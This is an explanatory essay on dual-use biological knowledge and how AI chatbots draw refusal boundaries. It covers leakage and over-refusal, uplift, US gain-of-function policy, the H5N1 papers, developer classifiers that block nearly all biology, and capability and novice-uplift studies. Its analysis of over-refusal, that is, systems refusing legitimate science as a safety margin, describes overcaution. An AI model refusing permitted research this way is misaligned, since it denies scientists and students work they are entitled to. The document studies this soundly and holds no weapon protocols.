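# Dual-use biological knowledge and the limits of learned refusal boundaries

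## Dual-use biology, refusals and two kinds of error

Companies that build AI chatbots train them to refuse requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. This is hard because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful in medicine and agriculture but could also help someone start an outbreak. Chatbots will therefore sometimes answer requests they should have refused, and sometimes refuse scientists doing ordinary work.

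Virology textbooks devote a chapter, usually under the heading of host range, to the question "What determines which animals a virus can infect?" A student might ask it before an exam, a vaccine researcher might ask it when choosing an animal in which to test a candidate vaccine, and someone who intends to kill people might ask it when starting to read about the subject. All three could type the same words, and a system that sees only the text cannot tell who sent which message. It can only weigh how much the answer would help the worst person likely to ask against how many harmless people would go without it if the system refused.

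The decision here is easy because any university library holds the answer, so the system should give it. As follow-up questions get more specific, the student stops asking early, but the vaccine researcher may continue for a long time because she works with real viruses and needs detail. When nobody could tell legitimate requests from malicious ones by their text, reading them more carefully will not separate them.

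### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and it writes answers by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on language models. Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text. That text includes scientific papers, books and online discussions about biology, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), so a model learns virology along with many unrelated subjects. In post-training, the developer uses examples and ratings of good answers to train the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests.

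A model learns to refuse only after it has learned from its training text. Unless the developer removed the dangerous material from that text beforehand, the model still has the knowledge it refuses to share.

A system's refusal boundary is the line between the requests it answers and those it declines. In practice there are two such lines, one set out in the developer's written policy and one produced by training. The second is not written down, so testers have to map it by sending the system questions.

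Refusals also have two possible sources. In a model refusal, the main model writes the refusal itself, and it can give a reason or answer the harmless part of the request. In a provider-filter refusal, the block comes from a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that the developer trains to stop requests or answers that look dangerous. The classifier can act before the main model has produced any text, or cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic runs its biology classifiers in real time on both what users write and what the model writes back. A provider can also use a fallback, which passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it outright. Anyone trying to fix the system needs to know which component refused, because retraining the main model has no effect on a question that the classifier stops first.

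### Leakage, over-refusal and uplift

Leakage occurs when a system gives a substantive answer to a request that it should refuse under the developer's policy. Over-refusal occurs when the system declines a request that it should answer under that policy. In statistical terms, leakage is a false negative and over-refusal is a false positive.

The two error rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly can be misleading. In a hypothetical example, a system receives 100,000 biology questions, ten of which should be refused. If it answers 10% of those ten and refuses 1% of the rest, it answers one harmful request and refuses about 1,000 legitimate ones, so the lower error rate produces far more errors. These counts do not show which error is worse, because the one answer could in principle matter more than the thousand refusals, or could contain nothing that a search engine would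 not have found.

Both definitions depend on the policy and ignore what happens afterwards. An answer the policy prohibits counts as an error even if it hurts nobody. A vaccine researcher may lose a week to a refusal that counts as correct because the policy required it. Developers sometimes write the policy to refuse requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A system with a strict enough policy can therefore block a good deal of science and still have a very low rate of over-refusal.

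To say how much a leaked answer matters one needs a further idea, uplift. This is the increase in a person's chance of achieving a harmful aim that the AI's help brings, compared with the best other help available:

uplift = P(success with the AI) − P(success with the best other help)

An answer can be accurate, detailed and alarming to read and still give no uplift, if the same person could have got just as far without it. Anthropic compares the AI with the internet, the easiest alternative to reach. That is sensible for a lone amateur, but for someone with a friend who is a trained microbiologist, it underestimates what they could do without the AI and makes the AI look more dangerous than it is.

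### How laboratories drew the line before AI

Governments restricted dual-use biology long before chatbots existed, and one of their early tools was a list of dangerous agents. In the US, a laboratory must register before it may hold any pathogen or toxin on the Federal Select Agent Program's list, and the government vets the people who will have access. A list is useful because everyone can tell what is on it. But an organism's name reveals little about what a scientist plans to do with it, and an experiment can make an unlisted organism more dangerous.

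In 2004 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually known as the Fink Report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report described seven types of experiment that deserved scrutiny because of their possible results, such as a pathogen that vaccines no longer work against. The council also recommended a standing committee of experts. This recommendation led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, founded in 2005 (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021, *Dual-Use Quickscan*).

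The board wrote the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) that scientists still quote. It covers life-science research that one can reasonably expect, on current understanding, to yield knowledge, products or technologies that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Almost any finding about viruses could contribute to harm after enough further steps, so the word "directly" keeps the category small. But the definition also requires a forecast of what other people will do. Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, noted that it is hard to know how attackers might use a given piece of knowledge without unusual insight into their minds.

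The tool that Vennis and colleagues built at the Netherlands Biosecurity Office shows how such rules work from day to day. A researcher answers yes, no or unknown to fifteen questions about her own project. One concerns host range, the subject of the student's question above, but she has to judge whether her work is likely to *alter* it. If she answers yes, she discusses the project with her institution's biorisk adviser but does not have to stop it. She repeats the exercise as results come in, because an experiment can turn out differently from its plan. Even fifteen answers of no make a dual-use problem unlikely without ruling it out. The tool was built partly because authorities had often looked at worrying research only when the scientists were about to publish it, by which time the knowledge existed.

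### US policy in 2026

On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces the DURC policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the 2017 guidance on potential pandemic pathogens. Scientists still speak of DURC, but federal funding now depends on whether research counts as "dangerous gain-of-function research".

The definition has two parts. First, the research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

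- a more harmful agent
- a weaker immune response or vaccine
- resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a changed host range
- a more susceptible host population
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

Second, it must be capable of causing significant harm to society. Research that meets both conditions cannot receive federal funding. Research that might meet them, called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, can receive federal funding only after an independent body reviews it and concludes that the ban does not apply.

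Most of these outcomes already appeared in the Fink Report, as Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the group Biosafety Now. The ban on work that matches one of them on a serious scale is new, and so is the policy's coverage of any biological agent that can do harm, without a list of named pathogens. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the result as a "single, clear standard" in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The standard may not be clear, because much depends on the difference between a substantial risk of a bad outcome and the potential for one. The United States Government sets the lower threshold, potential, at an outcome that relevant experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes what is technically possible but highly unlikely.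 Mondaq's legal commentary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, calls this distinction critical and notes that no pathogen list will settle it. Wain-Hobson likes the absence of a list, since none could anticipate everything that biologists will try.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the categories are broad enough to hamper the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a University of Minnesota news report. The policy does not, however, prohibit the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures. Whether it hampers outbreak response depends largely on how agencies apply the definition, which remains unsettled. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance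 in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. A newsletter entry by the law firm Jones Day (2026), dated 17 November, the day of the shorter deadline, still describes only the July text.

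The ban also has limits that guidance will not remove. It applies only to federal funding, and stopping similar privately funded work would take further legislation. The Select Agent rules remain in force alongside it. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves countries, institutions or people that the government has designated as a concern. Plans to produce computer-generated designs in the laboratory fall under the policy like any other laboratory work.

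### Known people, and text from strangers

This oversight depends on knowing who is doing what. Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist names the key people on the project and attests in writing whether the work might meet the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at her institution weighs the risks and benefits with her, and the independent body then has up to 90 days, where practicable, to make its recommendation. That body can ask for more information, and the scientist can change the experiment. If the work unexpectedly becomes banned research, she must halt it and report within 24 hours. A researcher who hides something risks losing federal life-science funding for up to five years.

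A chatbot replies within seconds to a sentence or two from an account that may be an hour old, and it sees only a fragment of what the person is doing. It can ask what the question is for, but it cannot check the reply, and a user who lies risks little more than losing the account. No one can take back an answer once the user has read it. Some of this changes with verified access, in which a provider gives wider permissions to users whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked, but ordinary chatbot users remain unverified.

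Another problem is that the American outcomes classify experiments, and few people who write to a chatbot are describing one. Explaining what determines host range is different from altering it, and the policy offers little guidance on how far an explanation may go. The United States Government does count an "information hazard" among the harms that research might cause, so the policy was plainly written with knowledge as well as organisms in mind. A developer can borrow its list of outcomes to fear, but not the committee, the named scientist or the three months.

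Companies that sell synthetic DNA are closer to the chatbot's position, since they also have to decide which requests to fill. Many of them screen the ordered sequences against those of dangerous pathogens. Gronvall observed in 2017 that no public data existed on how well this prevented misuse. She suspected that checking the customer might be more useful than checking the sequence, and asked for research to test this conjecture. It may apply even more to chatbots, because a typed question is much less precise than a DNA order.

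### Why developers singled out biology in 2025

Developers began to treat biology as a domain of its own in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it switched on stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, which include the classifiers described above. The company called the step precautionary. Its models now scored so well on its tests that it could no longer confidently rule out that the newest one would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology under its own risk framework, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

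Anthropic gives two main reasons for prioritizing biological risks, even though criminals use chatbots every day for fraud and malware. First, a virus, unlike a bomb, can spread far beyond the people an attacker set out to harm. Second, synthetic DNA is getting cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to buy, so a lack of know-how is a larger part of what still stops an attacker. A chatbot might supply some of the missing know-how by sorting reliable information from the contradictory mass online and by responding when somebody gets stuck, which a website cannot do. Anthropic considers this scenario low-probability and high-impact, and admits that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

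Both companies acted because they could not rule out danger. That is a defensible way to treat a possible catastrophe, but it affects where the refusal boundary goes. A developer that refuses only when danger is proven will refuse little and may give out dangerous information. Blocking every request it cannot show to be safe will turn away many more people, mostly students and scientists, because they are most of the people who ask about viruses.

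## What dangerous pathogen work shares with ordinary biology

A refusal rule turns away more students and scientists when their work has more in common with a weapon maker's. Biologists often describe the two kinds of work as continuous, which can mean four things. Both may use the same techniques. They may serve the same purposes, or at least pass through the same stages on the way to different ones. Questions about them may grow more detailed in steps so small that none is an obvious point to stop answering. Or both may require the same practical skill. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and some make it harder to decide what to refuse.

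### Techniques

Molecular biology students learn cell culture, cloning, DNA sequencing and protein purification from textbooks. Someone who wanted to misuse a pathogen would need several of the same techniques. Gronvall makthe broader claim that the skills and equipment for making a biological weapon are "largely the same" as those behind progress in medicine and agriculture, so a government cannot block access to them.

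She gave no data for this. Better evidence comes from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which examined two experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread between mammals. Few experiments have worried biosecurity experts more, yet the board noted in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that both teams had used "well-known techniques".

Technique is therefore not a useful basis for a refusal boundary. A system that refused questions about cloning would block questions about much of modern biology while withholding little that isn't already in a library. Two experiments can also use exactly the same techniques and differ enormously in danger because they involve different organisms or produce different results. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argue that evaluations of these models should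 assess what they would enable a person to do rather than which pathogens they cover. One reason is that biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a list of whole pathogens can miss a dangerous combination.

### Purposes

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's post about the classifiers on one of its most capable models, gives two examples of dual-use research. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who asks how to grow a virus, or what makes a venom dangerous, could be trying to help people or hurt them.

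The vaccine maker and the attacker want opposite things, but they share an intermediate goal, and a question often mentions only that goal. Both examples also show a little less than they seem to. A live vaccine normally contains a weakened strain, so its manufacturer grows something much less dangerous than an attacker would want. Venom does not spread from person to person, so captopril shows an overlap in toxicology, where the harm stays limited, but not in the pandemic virus research that worries developers most.

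Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information people use to create a bioweapon also serves to create an antidote or a vaccine. That is true of much of the information, but not all, because an attacker also has to get the agent to the victims, which isn't part of making a vaccine.

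Dangerous pathogen work and ordinary biology also share tools. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) discuss AI models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, instead of ordinary prose. They write that a model that can design antibodies to treat influenza could equally help someone make a virus more dangerous. The developer cannot remove one use and keep the other, because both depend on the same ability to predict how two molecules will fit together.

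Refusal rules can only address harm that somebody can anticipate, and sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harmful purpose. In 1943 Arthur Galston, a botany student, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers read it and used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, doubts that a reviewer looking for dual-use research would have flagged the thesis, since Galston wrote nothing about war. A refusal rule strict enough to catch it would have to block a good deal of botany, which no developer could accept.

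### Detail

The claim about gradual detail is easiest to judge with an example. A bacteriophage is a virus that infects bacteria and cannot infect people, and students often grow one in their first practical classes. Here are five questions about bacteriophages, in order of increasing detail:

1. What is a bacteriophage?
2. Why does a bacteriophage infect some bacteria and not others?
3. How do biologists count the bacteriophages in a sample?
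4. How should I plan a count for my practical class, and which controls do I need?
5. My count came out at zero this week, but the same sample worked last month. What should I check?

The first question belongs in a school textbook, and the second and third in a university one. Someone who asks the fourth is about to start work in a laboratory, and someone who asks the fifth is already working in one. Each question is close to the one before it, but the fifth is a very different request from the first.

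Refusing to answer questions about bacteriophages is not justified at any step, because even a perfect answer to the fifth question only helps someone grow a harmless virus. So detail alone is not a reason to refuse, and a system that treats troubleshooting as suspicious in itself will mostly turn away students whose experiments have failed.

Now suppose that the questions were about a virus that could start a pandemic. The first three would still be textbook questions, and answering them would provide almost no uplift because anyone can find the answers in a library. A case for refusing begins with the fourth question, where the answer would be a plan for a particular piece of work rather than an explanation. The case is stronger for the fifth, because the best other source of help with a failed experiment is an experienced colleague, and a malicious beginner may not have one. A legitimate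 virologist usually has one, so she loses less from a refusal than the usefulness of the answer would suggest.

Whether to draw the line before the fourth question or the fifth is a matter of judgement. It depends on how dangerous the virus is, how much of the answer is specific to it, and who is likely to be asking. But the example shows that a refusal boundary has to allow less detail as the subject becomes more dangerous.

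Anthropic's diagram for its classifier places content on a single scale with four bands: clearly benign content, a safety margin of content that is very likely benign, dual-use content, and clearly harmful content. The classifier's boundary is one line across this scale, and everything on the harmful side goes to a less capable model. When the company released Claude Fable 5, it put the line so close to the benign end that the classifier blocked almost all biology. In August 2026 it moved the line back toward the harmful end, after rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. The diagram is a fair summary of the policy, but it cannot show whether a request is in the dual-use band because of its subject or because of its detail. The difference matters because the developer has to decide how much of virology to allow if the subject is the problem, whereas the system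 could often answer in general terms if the problem is the detail.

### Practical skill

Biologists learn from practice to keep a culture free of contamination, to notice early that their cells look unhealthy, and to guess which step went wrong. Much of this skill carries over from one organism to another. If nearly all of it does, then anyone with ordinary laboratory training, including those who trained for good reasons, already has most of the skill that dangerous work requires.

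This claim has the thinnest support. Gronvall mentions skills together with equipment and does not separate hands-on skill from book knowledge. Nor does she estimate how far someone who had practised only on harmless microbes would get with a dangerous one. There are reasons to think that the skills transfer only partly. NSABB found that the two bird flu teams had worked with special containment, dedicated training, occupational health programmes and regular government inspections. A person working alone would have none of these, and some of the teams' competence belonged to their institutions as much as to the individual researchers.

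Even so, a chatbot's ability to respond when somebody gets stuck could matter most for practical skill, and the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam for AI models, concentrates on laboratory troubleshooting. The skill required may also be falling. Hanke and colleagues point out that AI models trained on biological data can increasingly predict results that scientists once had to find by trial and error. A person still has to carry out the remaining experiments, and nobody has shown how much easier those have become.

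### The bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012, experts with all the facts disagreed about where the line between safe and dangerous knowledge lies, which suggests that the line is not merely hard for outsiders to see.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the few people diagnosed with it, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Holtcamp adds that experts dispute this death rate because it leaves out people who fell ill but never saw a doctor. The virus did not spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper on this question to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers reported a modified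 H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research.

The US government asked the NSABB for advice, although the board had no legal power over the journals. In December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the main findings and that only researchers with a need to know receive the details. The board's main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk of publishing in full. The journals and the two scientists agreed to the redaction, though *Science* wanted a written government plan for sharing the details with scientists who needed them.

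Many of their colleagues thought the advice was wrong. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and public-health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers with additional data. The board met on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and heard a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

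All the members accepted the general rule in NSABB's report, which favours open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near term, or the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. They disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper fell under either exception.

The majority concluded that the data were not "immediately enabling". To them, the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing which mutations to look for might help health officials recognize a threatening strain in birds or pigs and choose strains for vaccines, and that withholding the results might damage the international cooperation the world relies on for warning of a pandemic.

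The six dissenters thought the same paper was immediately and directly enabling. Fouchier's viruses seemed to them about as dangerous as the original strain, and could also spread. They doubted the benefits too. Viruses in nature might not evolve along the path taken in the laboratory, so officials watching for Fouchier's mutations could miss the ones that mattered. The dissenters also thought surveillance was too poor to catch a highly transmissible influenza virus before it had spread.

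The reversal had several possible causes, which limits what it proves. The board had new data in March, so some members may have changed their minds for good scientific reasons. They also had a practical reason. Board member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that redaction could not work because there was no good international way to pass the details to those who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. In a leaked letter, another member, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of planning the meeting to bring about a reversal, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). (Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP's news.) CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports that the National Institutes of Health denied the accusation. An NIH official wrote that many members had found the briefing thorough,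 and that removing details could make the United States appear to be withholding vital health information from the countries most at risk.

None of these complications accounts for the 12 to 6 vote. Eighteen experts had the same paper, briefing and rule, and a third of them disagreed with the majority about whether publication was safe. They disagreed partly about facts, such as how dangerous the viruses were, and partly about forecasts, such as whether surveillance would improve in time to benefit. More careful wording of the rule would not have resolved either disagreement. A developer who asks biologists to label requests as safe or dangerous can expect some similar disagreement, and will have much less information to give them.

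Biologists still disagree. In 2014, after a series of accidents in US government laboratories, one group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks objectively. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such work was essential and could be done safely, and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess because its results were often unexpected, as Epstein recounts. The argument has continued since the federal ban of July 2026. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says agencies could apply the ban in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies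 adopt objective criteria for deciding which research counts as dangerous. Experts are still working out those criteria after more than two decades of debate.

### The case for a narrow line

Despite this overlap, many biosecurity experts would say that a line between dangerous pathogen work and ordinary biology is possible, and they have a strong case.

Pannu and colleagues argue that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society, and that only a few limited areas raise serious concern. They advise people who design tests and safeguards for AI models to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". Hanke and colleagues likewise expect that only a small fraction of biological AI models would need a risk-benefit review before development.

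Holtcamp describes two surveys that looked for dual-use work in research funded or overseen by the National Institutes of Health. Molly Stitt-Fischer and colleagues screened 3,444 progress summaries from 2009 and flagged 2.9% of them, about 100 projects, as having dual-use potential. Megan Morgan and colleagues screened 734 research registrations from 2004 to 2008 for the narrower category of dual-use research of concern. They flagged 1.6%, about a dozen, and decided after a closer look that none had results anyone could readily use to harm the public. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University who thought the H5N1 experiments should never have taken place, concluded that supervising so few projects could not bring science to a stop.

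Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask for complete instructions for making a virus that is both deadly and able to spread between people. The few scientists who might work on something similar have expert colleagues and a safety committee, so they do not need a public chatbot. The United States also no longer allows federal money to be used for some work of this kind. Its government holds that there are "clear cases" of research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks, and that nobody should undertake such research anywhere. Refusing such a request therefore does almost no harm, even if nearly everyone who sends it is merely curious.

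The argument from shared purposes also fails at this extreme. When the US health department set conditions in 2013 for funding work that made H5N1 more transmissible, it required that the resulting virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the department's most important condition. Vaccine makers usually justify growing a pathogen by saying they need it to prevent the disease. That defence doesn't apply to a virus that nature is very unlikely to produce, because the only realistic source of the disease would be the laboratory that made the virus.

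A gradual scale can still have a clear extreme. No exact temperature separates a hot bath from a dangerous one, but boiling water is clearly dangerous. The NSABB's decisions followed this pattern. Its members agreed unanimously that Kawaoka's paper was safe to publish, but they split over Fouchier's. Osterholm thought the board had only "kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", as he wrote in a passage quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). Despite the split, the board could say what would make Fouchier's paper more dangerous. It said the paper should not include further information that would enable someone to construct a virus both highly dangerous and transmissible between mammals.

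This argument shows that refusals can be useful despite the continuity between dangerous and ordinary work, and developers can and should refuse the most extreme requests. It is less helpful for deciding how far from the extreme refusals should reach. The surveys counted research projects, not questions, and a single harmless project can produce hundreds of questions about viruses. Morgan's reviewers also had to look more closely before clearing the dozen projects that had seemed worrying at first. A chatbot usually gets only the first look, and for statistical reasons some requests will remain ambiguous however well it reads them.

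If the dangerous material is such a small part of biology, a broad refusal rule is also more wasteful, because nearly everything it blocks is harmless. Anthropic has accepted some of that waste. Even after the August update, Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, which the company says makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to offer those researchers a form of verified access.

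## When explaining biology becomes help with a weapon

A broad refusal rule hinders science, which is justified only if the answers it blocks would have helped someone cause harm. Uplift is how much more the AI helps a person than the best other help they have. Because readers have different alternatives, the same answer can give them different amounts of uplift.

Take the student whose bacteriophage count came out at zero. A chatbot sends her a good list of likely causes, and two other people with the same problem get the same list. These are hypothetical chances of fixing the count within a week:

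| Reader | Best other help | Chance without the AI | Chance with the AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A search engine | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Expert | Long practice, and colleagues to ask | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Novice with a good library | A manual that lists the same causes | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A biologist grading a model's answer could not judge how much it added to the reader's ability to make a weapon without knowing who the reader was and what other sources that person could have consulted. The developer does not know these things either, and has to estimate them when it writes a refusal policy.

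Who gains more from an AI's help also depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose an AI raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a trained team's chance from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance has grown tenfold and the team's by half, but the novice's has risen by 0.09 percentage points and the team's by 10. It would take about 110 such novices to add as much risk as the one team. Whether novices or experts are the bigger worry therefore depends partly on how many of each want to cause harm, which nobody knows.

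### An exam in troubleshooting

Some early tests of dangerous knowledge in AI models were similar to school exams. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biology and chemistry. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) thought that these questions often resembled a science quiz. A model that does well on a quiz knows what is in books, but a person could read those books without the model, so the score is weak evidence of uplift. Help with a failed experiment is different because it usually comes from a colleague rather than a book.

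The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is meant to measure whether a model could stand in for that colleague. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the test's co-publisher, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, and 57 virologists helped develop it. Many questions came from problems these virologists had met in their own experiments, and the developers wanted questions that were hard to answer with a search engine.

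Expert virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and the questions came from their own specialities. Their scores were low partly because a respondent has to pick out every true statement from a list and no false ones, so one mistake loses all credit for the question. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts, and the company's newer model, o3, reached the 95th percentile.

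Those scores are now out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, and Fable 5 is the version with safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the VCT, about two and a half times the expert average. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had scored 57%. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the expert average, and its recent models exceed that threshold so easily that the test no longer provides reassurance.

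AI Frontiers argued from the 2025 scores that the probability of a deliberate release would grow by orders of magnitude if hundreds of millions of people could get from a chatbot the skills held by a few hundred people from top virology programmes. This assumes that people who use a model can do what the model can do on an exam. Ho and Berg thought the VCT more informative than its rivals, but cautioned that while a low score on such tests is good evidence of low risk, a high score is ambiguous. Finding out what a high score means requires giving people the model and observing what they do.

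### Novices at a computer

The earliest studies of this kind found little evidence that AI helped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes an OpenAI study that compared 100 participants with and without GPT-4. The model made their answers about creating biological threats slightly more accurate at most, and the difference was not statistically significant. In an exercise by RAND, a research organisation, attack plans written with AI help were no more viable than those written without it.

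Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them tasks from eight collections, including the VCT. Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. On the VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Zhang and colleagues give a score of 22.2% for experts working without AI.

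The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall, and the review article repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, or a gain of about 12 percentage points. That is still a large uplift on these tasks.

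The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a test of molecular biology, for example, a model working alone scored 49%, novices using AI scored 25%, and experts without AI scored 33%. So users do not automatically match the model's score, although the alarming interpretation of the VCT depends on their doing so. Novices are bad at deciding what to ask and which answers to believe.

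AI made no significant difference in one of the eight collections, a long virology problem on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI had little to add because they had given all the novices the published paper containing the key method. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to answer. The written and multiple-choice results also come mostly from only ten people.

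### Novices in a laboratory

None of these participants had to do laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage holds in a laboratory. They ran a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets help from an LLM, so the groups should otherwise be similar.

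The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025, with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. The researchers let 77 participants use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and restricted the other 76 to the internet. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no lessons in technique. The five tasks modelled the stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The AI companies' safety classifiers were off, so blocking by those classifiers cannot explain the results.

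Three of the tasks formed a core sequence: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, but a difference of one person could easily be chance. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, and it includes both AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it.

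Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that the effect is positive. (The interval for the whole sequence has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The practical effect of a ratio of 1.4 depends on the person's chance of success without AI. It would raise a 50% chance to about 70%, but a 5% chance only to about 7%.

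AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. About 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded roughly six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistically significant among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

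### What the trial can and cannot show

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected a larger effect, forecasting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. The result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. One of METR's researchers helped to run the trial.

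The trial is poor evidence that AI gave no help at all, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had planned for. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the sequence, so it would probably have missed an effect of that size.

The 5% figure is also not an estimate of a stranger's chance of producing a virus, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and divided it into tasks, so participants never had to assemble a complete project. Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that a laboratory trial could overstate uplift by providing equipment that an attacker would have to find. They also thought it could understate uplift, because a real attacker might have more time and determination than a paid volunteer.

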